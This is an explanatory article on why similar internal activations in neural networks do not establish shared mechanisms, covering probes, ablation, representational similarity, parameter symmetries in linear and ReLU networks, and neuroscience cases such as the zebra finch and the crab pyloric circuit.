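# How neural networks with similar activations can work differently, and what this means for claims about mechanism

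## What activations show, and what it takes to call a state a mechanism

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure. They record the values of the internal units while the network runs and look for patterns that match something they can name, such as how deeply a bracket is nested or whether a model is about to refuse a request. Neuroscientists have long done the same with recordings from animal brains. Both groups face the same difficulty, because a claim about mechanism is about what produces what, and a recording shows only which values occur together.

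Better instruments do not remove this difficulty. Even though researchers can read every unit of an artificial network exactly, two networks can have nearly the same internal activity on the tested inputs and still compute different things, or produce the same outputs in different ways.

### A network with two hidden units

A simple network might have two inputs, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output. One table of weights, W₁, turns the inputs x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and a second, W₂, turns those into the output ŷ = W₂h. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input. The network's function is the map from inputs to outputs, here ŷ = W₂W₁x, over all possible inputs unless a narrower set is specified. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study larger networks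 of this form because their mathematics is simple enough to solve on paper.

Let W₁ pass the two inputs through unchanged and let W₂ = (1, 1), so that the network adds its inputs. If W₂ is changed to (1, −1), the network subtracts the second input from the first. The two networks compute different functions, but their hidden activations are identical for every input because W₁ is the same.

Conversely, two networks can compute the same function with different activations. Doubling every weight in W₁ and halving every weight in W₂ doubles the hidden activations, but the network still adds. Any invertible matrix Q gives another example, because replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. Braun and colleagues prove that a network's function and its activations do not determine each other.

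If one pattern of activation can go with many functions, a match between two networks' activations does not show that they compute the same thing, though researchers usually offer such a match as evidence of a shared mechanism. Nor does a mismatch show that the networks compute different things, if one function can go with many patterns of activation. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that when outputs differ, activations must differ at some layer too, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference. In the adding and subtracting networks, the last layer does account for all of it.

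Recording the output as well would tell those two apart, but it would not reveal every difference. If researchers only try inputs in which both numbers are equal, a readout of (1, 1) and a readout of (2, 0) give the same hidden activations and the same outputs. The difference appears only when the numbers are unequal, as in (1, 0). The probe inputs, meaning those on which researchers record activations, therefore limit what any comparison can establish. Klabunde and colleagues warn that, in practice, two models may agree on a test set because its items are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out the disagreement.

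Testing more inputs does not always reveal a difference between two networks. For example, two networks might each have two hidden units that both compute the sum of the inputs, so that h₁ = h₂ = x₁ + x₂. The first network's output uses only h₁, with W₂ = (1, 0), and the second's uses only h₂, with W₂ = (0, 1). Their activations and outputs match on every possible input, yet setting h₁ to zero reduces the first network's output to zero and leaves the second's unchanged. Even a complete recording of normal operation therefore cannot distinguish the networks, but inspecting their weights or intervening on a hidden unit can.

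### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers commonly read activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable from that layer. However, a probe may reach high accuracy by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that assigns random labels to word types. If a probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

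A second approach needs no labels. Researchers collect the activations for all probe inputs as the columns of a matrix H and compute the similarity matrix HᵀH, which holds the inner product for each pair of inputs. For the adding network and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the rows of HᵀH are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The subtracting network has the same matrix. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares such matrices across networks, brains or people, typically by correlating them. Rotating the hidden activations leaves HᵀH unchanged, which is useful when the numbering of units is arbitrary, but it also means the matrix does not show which unit carries what.

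Linear prediction asks instead how well the activations of network A predict those of network B. With both sets centred on their means, the score is

R² = 1 − min_M ‖H_B − M H_A‖² / ‖H_B‖²,

where M ranges over all matrices of the right size. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. The measure is asymmetric, so A may predict B well while B predicts A badly. When a layer has more units than there are probe inputs, the fit can be perfect for almost any pair of networks, and the score then means little unless it holds up on fresh inputs.

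Interventions change activations while the network runs. In ablation, researchers remove a component, or set it to zero or a reference value, and measure how the behaviour changes. In patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy selected activations from the first run into the second, to see whether the second output becomes more like the first. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples of one behaviour minus the average on examples of another.

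### Four claims of rising strength

The sentence "this layer represents bracket depth" can stand for claims of very different strength:

1. The information is decodable: a trained readout recovers depth from the activations.
2. The network uses the information: changing it changes later activations or the output in the expected way.
3. The component has a specified role: it carries out a stated operation, such as finding the bracket that the next one must close.
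4. The roles form a mechanism: the parts depend on one another in stated ways, and together they produce the behaviour.

The two networks that duplicate the sum show that recorded activations alone cannot in general support the second of these claims. Other knowledge, such as how training arrived at the weights, might make up some of the shortfall, but it is less clear how much.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out a preliminary principle and five more for moving up this scale. They argue from earlier cases in neuroscience and machine learning and report no new experiment. The preliminary principle is that every inference depends on how researchers measured. For example, the results of activation patching can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use. The first of the five principles treats the object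 of explanation (a neuron, a direction, a group of components) as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, task variables can still be decoded from the population after researchers exclude the individually selective neurons, so a search confined to selective neurons would miss much of the information about the task. The other principles cover the steps between the four claims and a return to the starting point afterwards.

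### From decodable to used

To show that a network uses decoded information, researchers have to link that information to something downstream. The most direct way is to remove or alter it and check that behaviour changes as predicted. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this for language models. They removed the direction that a linear probe had found from the activations and measured the change in performance. The ease with which a probe decoded a property did not reliably predict how much the property affected the model's performance.

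An experiment with brackets shows the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses, in a task where the right answer is known in advance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model must identify the most recent bracket still open. Probes could recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream, the running set of activations to which each layer adds. At a closing bracket, almost all attention (the operation that moves information between positions in the sequence) in the second of the two layers went to the matching open bracket.

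Intervening on these signals had different effects. Removing the directions that encoded depth barely changed accuracy over long distances, and neither did removing a small set of directions that encoded distance. Removing the same number of random directions as in the distance set did substantial damage, so an intervention of that size was strong enough to matter. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 0.014. Patching also pointed to attention. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one restored no performance before the second layer's attention step and restored it completely from that step onwards.

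The model may still use depth and distance. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities from which the model computes its attention, they found that the decoded directions helped determine where attention went. Their residual-stream ablations show only that the model can do without those directions at the place of removal. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on retrieving a single item, which may favour one decisive link over many small contributions.

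Decodability is also a poor guide to location. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A probe along one fixed direction picked out the early layers, 0 to 15, but intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe's results did not single out layer 5, although it was perfectly accurate there. The mismatch was different in a second model, BAGEL, where the information was decodable only in certain layers and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

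### From used to role

An intervention that changes behaviour shows that the behaviour depends on the component in some way, but not what the component does. Hu and colleagues take their main example from the zebra finch, a songbird that learns one stereotyped courtship song. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues studied Nif, a brain area that sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area believed to generate the song's timing.

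They first silenced Nif temporarily with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, and their songs were badly degraded, resembling the unstructured babbling of juveniles. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, which rules out leakage into HVC as the explanation. From this experiment alone, one would conclude that Nif helps produce the song.

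The permanent lesions had a different effect. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides of the brain began to sing again two days later, and their songs were close to normal even though they had not practised in between. To see what happened during the silent interval, the experimenters destroyed Nif on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell sharply at first, then recovered over hours while the birds were not singing. The patterns tied to song took days to regain their earlier form, and the song recovered alongside them.

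So HVC can produce the learned song without Nif, but not in the first hours after losing its usual input. Silencing Nif damaged the song by temporarily disrupting HVC, which lies downstream. Otchy and colleagues found a similar effect in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill, but permanent lesions left it intact when testing resumed days later.

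The finch also exposes a weakness in scores that researchers use for artificial networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, define the necessity of a set of components S for a behaviour as

necessity = 1 − (average performance with S ablated) / (average performance of the intact model).

Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when researchers replace everything outside S with reference values. Measured by song quality, Nif's necessity would be high 20 minutes after silencing and close to zero two days after a lesion. An ordinary trained network does not recover over days as the bird's brain does, but its later components can partly compensate for a missing one within a single run, by an amount that depends on the input.

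As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose stating the operation that the component supposedly performs and deriving predictions that a rival account would not share. These predictions cover where and when the effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay the same. In the finch, one account is that Nif supplies content for the song, and the other is that it supplies background excitation that HVC can learn to do without. Only the second predicts that the bird's own song will return without practice. For artificial networks, Barez and colleagues recommend two further tests of a component's role. An interchange test swaps the component's activations between inputs that call for different behaviours and checks that the output follows the swap. A specificity test measures the effect of an intervention on behaviours that the component should not influence.

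Steering needs the same caution. A direction that reliably shifts behaviour has causal influence, but adding it may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of influence, but not as a sufficient explanation of the behaviour.

### From roles to a mechanism

Even a correct list of the parts' roles doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice that must wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons in a premotor area on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts the coming movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might hold redundant copies, or each might need the other. Recordings are consistent with all three possibilities. Nuo Li and colleagues therefore briefly silenced one side,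 and its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. These results suggest that the two sides are partly redundant modules, either of which can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

Silencing one side alone would not have revealed this arrangement, and the same is true of the control of rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, describes two structures connected directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Permanently removing either one causes only temporary deficits, but removing both causes lasting ones. To establish how a system is organised, researchers therefore have to disturb parts in combination and measure the intermediate quantities that the proposed dependencies predict.

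The fifth principle is to return to the original object of study and ask what stays constant across training runs, tasks and model sizes. What stays constant may be at a different level from the one where the analysis began. In language models, for example, the algorithm that a group of components carries out can persist through training while the components themselves change. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. Independently trained autoencoders found different individual features but recovered the same subspaces. A claim about a mechanism may therefore hold for an algorithm but not for the components that carried it out in one model, or for a subspace but not for the features that someone has named within it.

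## Two-layer networks solved exactly

In a small enough network, we can work out everything that recorded activity leaves undetermined. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data, and two hidden units that copy them, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The task is to output the sum of the inputs. The readouts 2h₁, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₂ all do this perfectly on the data. Networks with these readouts have the same hidden activations on every input, but their outputs differ when x₁ and x₂ are unequal or when someone changes a hidden unit's activation.

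| Readout | Output on (3, 3) | Output on (3, 1) | Output on (3, 3) after zeroing h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h₁ | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2h₂ | 6 | 2 | 6 |

All three networks have a readout of the form (1 + a)h₁ + (1 − a)h₂, with a equal to 1, 0 or −1, and their output is (x₁ + x₂) + a(x₁ − x₂). The second term is zero whenever the inputs are equal, so data with equal inputs cannot determine a, however much there is. Setting h₁ to zero changes the output to (1 − a)x₂, which depends on a even when the inputs are equal.

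Networks with matching activations can thus differ in their later layers, on untested inputs and in how they respond to intervention. A similarity measure can miss further differences because it discards information. For example, a network with h₁ = √2x₁, a second hidden unit that always outputs 0, and the readout √2h₁ also outputs 6 on (3, 3). For two inputs (x, x) and (x′, x′), its hidden activations have the inner product 2xx′, exactly as in the copying networks. Any measure computed from HᵀH alone would therefore score the hidden layers as identical on such inputs, although the copying networks use two hidden units and this network uses only one.

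### Would recording every layer settle the matter?

With equal inputs, recording every layer instead of a single one does not help distinguish the three copying networks, because they have the same activations in the input, hidden and output layers throughout the data.

The reply holds when no hidden unit's activity is a weighted sum of the others' activity. If H contains the hidden activations and Y the outputs, this condition means that the rows of H are linearly independent, so the readout equation W₂H = Y has exactly one solution. With equal inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so the condition fails and a stays free. Adding (3, 1) to the probe inputs would fix this. But the condition also fails whenever there are fewer probe inputs than hidden units, which is common in wide networks. If two units compute the same function, no choice of inputs can satisfy the condition.

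Anyone with access to the weights can look up a. But comparisons between networks usually rely on activations, and comparisons with brains have to. It therefore matters how much the weights can vary while the network still solves the task, and how much of that variation shows up in the activations.

### The set of optimal weights

Braun and colleagues answer this exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. They assume that training minimises the mean squared error, and that the hidden layer has at least as many units as the input or the output layer, whichever is smaller. Under these assumptions every local minimum of the error is also a global one, and the weights are optimal exactly when

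W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx.

Here Σ_xx is the average product of the inputs with one another over the training data, and Σ_yx is the average product of the targets with the inputs. The equation constrains only the product W₂W₁, and only in the directions that the training inputs span.

Input directions then fall into three groups. Relevant directions help predict the target, irrelevant directions vary in the data but do not help predict it, and unobserved directions never occur in the data. In the equal-inputs example, (1, 1) is relevant and (1, −1) is unobserved. The first layer may pass irrelevant directions into the hidden layer as long as the readout cancels them, and it may do anything with unobserved directions. The readout may take any value along hidden directions in which the activations have no component, which is why the number a is free.

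Among the optimal solutions, Braun and colleagues single out those that also minimize some quantity. In the table below, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and the columns of X are the training inputs.

| Solution type | Quantity minimised, beyond the training error | Similarity matrix on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost unrestricted |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | Almost unrestricted |
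| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², activations plus readout weights | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all weights | Unique |

The least-squares condition makes the network ignore unobserved directions. It doesn't determine how the computation is divided between the two layers, so the hidden activations can still vary. The two minimum-norm conditions do determine this, up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, which leaves the similarity matrix HᵀH unchanged. Braun and colleagues call activations task-specific when the training data fully determine this matrix, and task-agnostic when it depends on which optimal weights the network has.

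Braun and colleagues illustrate the contrast with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each item is a random input vector, and its target has 31 entries that mark its place in the tree (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not a bird). In the minimum representation-norm network, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm network, the similarities between activations also reflect those between the random input vectors. They also found weights that solve the task equally well, but for which the hidden activations of the 16 items, plotted together, outline an elephant.

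Even a unique similarity matrix does not determine how much each hidden unit contributes to the output. For the equal-inputs task, the minimum weight-norm network keeps only the sum of the inputs, along some direction (cos θ, sin θ) in the hidden layer, and every angle θ gives the same norm. Zeroing h₁ leaves a fraction sin²θ of the output, so on (3, 3) the ablated network can output anything from 0 to 6, depending on θ. This is the same range as in the three copying networks, even though the similarity matrix is now fixed.

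### Comparison scores on a random walk

To test how this freedom affects the usual comparison methods, Braun and colleagues simulated networks with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, trained on four random examples. They let the weights drift for 100 steps within the set of optimal solutions, which changed the hidden activations but not the outputs on the training data. As the weights drifted, they compared pairs of networks, some with the same function and some with different ones.

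Linear prediction gave slightly higher scores on average for networks with the same function, but the type of solution mattered far more. Among networks with different functions, least-squares networks were the best predictors and minimum weight-norm networks the worst, probably because their hidden layers use different numbers of dimensions. A least-squares network also represents irrelevant directions, so it can give four training inputs four linearly independent patterns, from which a linear fit can reproduce almost anything. A task-specific layer cannot do this because it uses only two dimensions here. A high score may therefore reflect a source layer that uses many dimensions rather than a shared computation.

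Representational similarity analysis was no more reliable when one of the networks was task-agnostic. The correlation between the two networks' similarity matrices rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, although neither network's function changed. The correlation stayed constant between two task-specific networks. But it was imperfect between a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network that computed the same function, because the two conditions determine different similarity matrices.

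A linear decoder fitted to the activations at the start of a walk soon failed. Neuroscientists have recorded similar drift in several species and brain regions, and animal circuits can produce the same rhythm under many parameter settings. The simulation shows that activity can drift without any change in function, but it does not show whether this is why activity drifts in brains.

### Pressures that favour task-specific activations

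If computing the function does not require activations to follow the structure of the task, something else must explain why they often do. Braun and colleagues examine whether task-specific activations have an advantage that training or evolution could select for.

Neither better generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs rules out task-agnostic hidden activations. Once a network is optimal on its training data, its error on new data depends only on what W₂W₁ does in directions absent from the training inputs, and any choice there is compatible with such activations. If independent noise of variance σ² is added to each input, the expected error rises by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖². Minimising this increase selects the least-squares solutions, but it also constrains only the product of the two layers.

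Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight has an effect proportional to the hidden activation that the weight multiplies, and an error in the first layer reaches the output through the readout weights. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the expected error over P training examples is

(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c),

where c does not depend on the choice of optimal weights. Apart from the constants, this is the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm solutions, so those solutions alone are the most robust to parameter noise.

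A hidden unit can be strongly active and still have a readout weight of zero. Such a unit passes no input noise to the output and has no effect on generalisation. But if its readout weight fluctuates around zero, its activity adds error to the output, and more activity adds more error. Parameter noise therefore penalises activity that the task does not need. The proof concerns networks that are as robust as possible to this noise, so a network that tolerates only some of it may still have unnecessary activity.

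### From linear networks to digits

Most networks in use are nonlinear. A common nonlinear unit is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted input z. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Training started from small random weights and produced a similarity matrix organised by digit class. They then optimised the weights again so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

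This second network keeps the class labels but not necessarily the function, since its probabilities and its answers on new images may have changed. The freedom may come from this weaker requirement, and matching the probabilities closely might remove it.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with similar output distributions can have dissimilar representations. The models it studies assign label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)), where f(x) is the activation vector in the last hidden layer and g(y) is a vector for the label. This family includes image classifiers and many language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, and their vectors span the whole activation space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.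 The spanning condition rules out hidden directions that don't affect the readout, which were a source of freedom in the linear networks. The linear map can still change HᵀH, but it doesn't affect measures based on canonical correlations.

Two models with nearly equal probabilities can still have activations that no linear map relates. Nielsen and colleagues construct two such models, which agree on the most likely label for every input but rank the other labels differently. Lengthening the label vectors g(y) moves both models' probability toward the shared top label, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, goes to zero. The activations stay fixed and are still not linearly related. Similarly, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss with dissimilar activations. Some trained classifiers of small photographs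 also had dissimilar activations despite similarly good performance. In synthetic experiments, however, wider networks tended to have more similar activations, so the construction gives little indication of how often the problem arises.

ReLU networks can also compute exactly the same function with different weights. Braun and colleagues took digit networks trained from eight random starts and changed their weights without changing their outputs. They rescaled units, duplicated units, or added units with random incoming weights and a readout of zero. They also changed first-layer weights in input directions absent from the data, such as pixels that are blank in every image. When noise was near zero, none of the changes raised the test error. The effects of larger noise followed the pattern that the linear theory predicts. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights in the absent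 directions. Parameter noise harmed the rescaled networks and those with extra units more than the originals, though duplication did less damage because the copies' errors partly average out.

### Two families of networks for one task

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It studies parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same on every possible input. This is a stricter standard than in the equal-inputs example, where the networks' outputs match only on the data.

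Their running example is exclusive-or. The inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), and the label is 1 when the two signs differ and 0 when they match. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLUs from random starting weights, and 296 of them reached a loss close to zero. These fell into six types, which form two families. In one family the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, and in the other only on their sum. With u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, a network from each family is

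difference network: ŷ = 2max(0, u) − max(0, u + √2) + 1/√2

sum network: ŷ = max(0, v + √2) − 2max(0, v) − 1/√2.

Both networks output about 0.71 on the two points with label 1 and −0.71 on the two with label 0, but they compute different functions. At (0, 0), which is not in the training data, the difference network outputs −0.71 and the sum network outputs 0.71, so they would classify this point differently. The off-diagonal entries of their similarity matrices have a correlation of only −0.03.

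Adding a third hidden unit to the difference network can make its similarity matrix closely match the sum network's. Suppose the unit computes max(0, v + √2) and has a readout weight of zero. The network's output stays the same on every input, but the correlation between the two matrices rises from −0.03 to 0.69. Tripling the new unit's incoming weights raises it to 0.99. A researcher who compared only the similarity matrices would conclude that the two networks work alike, even though the unit that produces the match has no effect on the output.

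### Essential and auxiliary activity

The example works because the similarity matrix is a sum with one term for each hidden unit,

HᵀH = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ lists the activations of unit j on the probe inputs. Theiss and colleagues prove that every symmetry in their catalogue changes these terms through three operations or their inverses:

- Adding features: new units enter with readouts that are zero or that cancel one another, and each contributes a new term.
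- Duplicating a feature: k identical units share the readout of the original, which multiplies its term by k.
- Scaling a feature: multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by α > 0 and dividing its readout by α multiplies its term by α².

Some terms have to be present and others do not. A ReLU unit bends the network's function along the boundary where its weighted input crosses zero, and several units may share the same boundary. Theiss and colleagues write β for the sum, over those units, of each unit's readout times the length of its incoming weight vector (bias included). If β is not zero, the function bends at the boundary and the boundary is essential, meaning that every network these symmetries can reach needs at least one unit for it. If β is zero, the bends cancel and the units are dispensable.

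The similarity matrix therefore splits into an essential part and an auxiliary part. Scaling can give each term in either part any positive weight, so the auxiliary part may be far larger than the essential one. In trained networks, too, the largest signals are sometimes not the most important. In the enlarged difference network, the essential part still has a correlation of −0.03 with the sum network's matrix, and the match comes entirely from the auxiliary unit.

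### Similarity limits that do not depend on the function

Theiss and colleagues study how much a similarity score can change while the network's function stays the same. They fix a reference matrix, which might come from brain recordings, and consider all networks that the symmetries connect to a given starting network. The range of correlations with the reference widens as the networks gain hidden units, until it reaches its limits at some finite number of units. These limits depend on the type of hidden unit, the probe inputs and the reference matrix, but not on what the network computes, because auxiliary units can carry any feature that a ReLU can produce on the probe inputs and can grow large enough to outweigh the other units.

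If the reference matrix comes from another network with the same type of hidden unit, the upper limit is always 1, and as many extra hidden units as that network has are enough to reach it. For an arbitrary reference matrix, the result depends on the probe inputs. If they are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one, then correlations arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1 are possible for every function and every reference matrix. With P probe inputs, the proof guarantees this once the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more hidden units than the minimum for its function, which is 4,949 extra units for 100 inputs. The exclusive-or example, which adds a single unit, suggests that fewer may be enough.

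Affine independence is easy to satisfy with high-dimensional inputs. A hundred images with several hundred pixels each will normally meet it. It fails when there are many probe inputs in few dimensions, and the geometry of the inputs then partly constrains the similarities a network can produce. Theiss and colleagues consider a network with a single input, probed at −1, 0 and 1. In the reference matrix, −1 and 1 are alike and 0 is unlike both. No ReLU network can have a positive correlation with this matrix. A unit that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, where its activation is the average of the other two, so the similarity between the end points cannot exceed their average similarity to the middle. Comparisons are therefore somewhat safer when the probe inputs have dependencies of this kind.

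These results are about which networks exist. The extreme cases need auxiliary units with carefully chosen features, and nothing so far implies that training would produce them.

### How minimum-norm selection restores a unique geometry

As in the linear case, the freedom shrinks if the network has the smallest squared weight norm possible for its function. Suppose a ReLU's incoming weight vector has length p and its readout vector has length q. Rescaling the unit can change p and q without changing the function, provided the product pq stays the same. The unit adds p² + q² to the squared weight norm, which is at least 2pq, with equality only when p = q. An essential boundary therefore adds at least 2‖β‖. Units that contribute nothing to the function can only increase the norm, so their weights are all zero at the minimum.

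For networks that reach this lower bound, the auxiliary part of the similarity matrix disappears, and each essential boundary enters with weight ‖β‖. The same number measures how strongly the function bends there, so the geometry now reflects the function. One ambiguity remains. The units max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend the function along the same boundary and differ only by the linear term z, so a network may be able to use either one or a mixture. Theiss and colleagues prove that the similarity matrix is nevertheless unique if three conditions hold:

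1. The network is wide enough to reach the lower bound.
2. The activation function is not purely symmetric around zero, which is true of ReLU.
3. The matrices βwᵀ are linearly independent across the essential boundaries, where w is the unit-length incoming weight vector for each boundary.

All six types of exclusive-or network meet these conditions, and their minimum-norm similarity matrices stay the same however many hidden units one adds.

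Even a simple tent function, max(0, 1 − |x|), violates the third condition. It rises from zero at −1 to a peak at 0 and falls back to zero at 1. Three units can build it from the left, as max(0, x + 1) − 2max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and three mirror-image units can build it from the right. After rescaling, both versions have the smallest possible squared norm, 4 + 4√2, but their similarity matrices differ when the probe inputs extend beyond 1. With three to five hidden units, these are the only two minimum-norm matrices. With six or more, every mixture of the two is also possible.

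The minimum representation-norm criterion, which parameter noise favours in linear networks, can fail more badly with ReLUs. If a single unit computes max(0, x − 2) and the probe inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the unit outputs zero on all three. Scaling up its incoming weights and scaling down its readout then lowers the norm towards zero without reaching a minimum, so the criterion selects no solution.

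Even when minimizing the weight norm gives a unique geometry, that geometry is unique only for a given function. The difference and sum networks still have a correlation of −0.03 after each has reached its own minimum weight norm. Minimizing the norm also doesn't determine which unit carries a feature. Several copies of a unit can share the feature in any proportion at the same total norm, and ablating one copy removes only its share.

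### Does training meet the conditions?

Braun and colleagues do not establish how training would reach a particular solution, but they point to implicit regularisation, gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions, often ones with small norms, without an explicit penalty. Their digit network is consistent with this idea, since its similarity matrix was task-specific before they altered it. But they started it from small weights because these are known to encourage task-specific activations. When the initial weights are large, a wide network can fit its data while its hidden features stay close to their random starting values, so much of its auxiliary activity should remain after training.

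An explicit penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay, gives a firmer reason to expect small norms. A network that minimizes the loss plus the penalty must have the smallest norm among all networks of its size that compute the same function. Otherwise, switching to a smaller-norm network would reduce the penalty without changing the loss. Weight decay also shrinks the incoming weights of idle units, because when a unit's readout is zero, the loss has no gradient on those weights and only the penalty changes them. Real training may stop well above the minimum, however, and neither Braun and colleagues nor Theiss and colleagues report how close ordinary networks come to it.

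The exclusive-or runs offer only partial evidence. Their training objective had no penalty on the weights, and their loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so nothing in the objective limits the norm. At the loss that Theiss and colleagues required, outputs have a magnitude of roughly 28 instead of 0.71. The six types can still be compared at equal outputs, where the smallest squared norm, leaving out the output bias, is 4 for two types and about 7.5 for the other four. Of the 296 successful runs, 171 ended in the two types with the smaller norm and 125 in the other four. Training may somewhat favor small norms here, but it did not reliably find the smallest. The runs also cannot show whether training removes auxiliary activity, because two hidden units are too few to produce any.

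Another argument for expecting unique geometries is that harder problems have fewer solutions, so networks trained on broad or complex tasks should converge on the same activations. Theiss and colleagues object that this does not follow when models grow along with their tasks, because the additional units make room for more auxiliary activity. Task difficulty alone therefore cannot explain the observed similarities between large trained networks, and some pressure on how networks implement their functions has to be part of the explanation.

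For deeper networks, even the list of changes that preserve the function is incomplete. Theiss and colleagues prove their theorems for networks with one hidden layer, and they do not claim that their symmetries include every such change. More changes can become possible across layers, for instance when an intermediate layer loses distinctions that the function does not need.

Where the theory applies, researchers can check part of what it requires. At the minimum weight norm, every ReLU has incoming and readout weights of equal length, and no active unit has a readout of zero. Both properties are easy to see in an artificial network's weights. Brain recordings do not include the weights, so researchers comparing a network with a brain have to assume that the corresponding condition holds in the brain.

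## The crab's stomach circuit: one rhythm from many parameter settings

Biologists can look for the same kind of hidden variation in the pyloric circuit, a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that drives stomach muscles with a rhythm that repeats every second or two. The circuit lies in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that keeps producing the rhythm in a dish after biologists remove it from the animal.

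The rhythm has three phases. The anterior burster (AB) neuron fires in bursts, and electrical connections make two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons burst with it, so the three act as a pacemaker. Their bursts inhibit the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons, which fire once the inhibition ends. The LP neuron recovers sooner, so the firing order is PD, LP, PY. The LP neuron also inhibits the pacemaker, and the LP and PY neurons inhibit each other.

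The strength of each connection is a conductance, which measures how easily ions pass through a given type of channel in the cell's membrane. At a synapse, the current into the receiving cell is

I = g s (V − E),

where V is the cell's voltage, E is the voltage at which the current stops, s is the degree to which the synapse is active, and g is the maximal conductance. During a short recording g stays the same while s and V change, much as a network's weights stay the same while its activations change. Each neuron also has intrinsic conductances for its own sodium, potassium and calcium channels, among others. They determine whether the cell fires steadily, in bursts or not at all.

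### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set these conductances. They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different intrinsic conductances. They gave each of the seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from 0 nanosiemens (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens (strong enough to hold the receiving cell near the voltage E). They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

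About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A model circuit passed if every feature lay within two standard deviations of the lobster average, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) did. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them, and the strengths of six of the seven synapses covered the whole range from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the passing circuits, and it is also weak in the animal.

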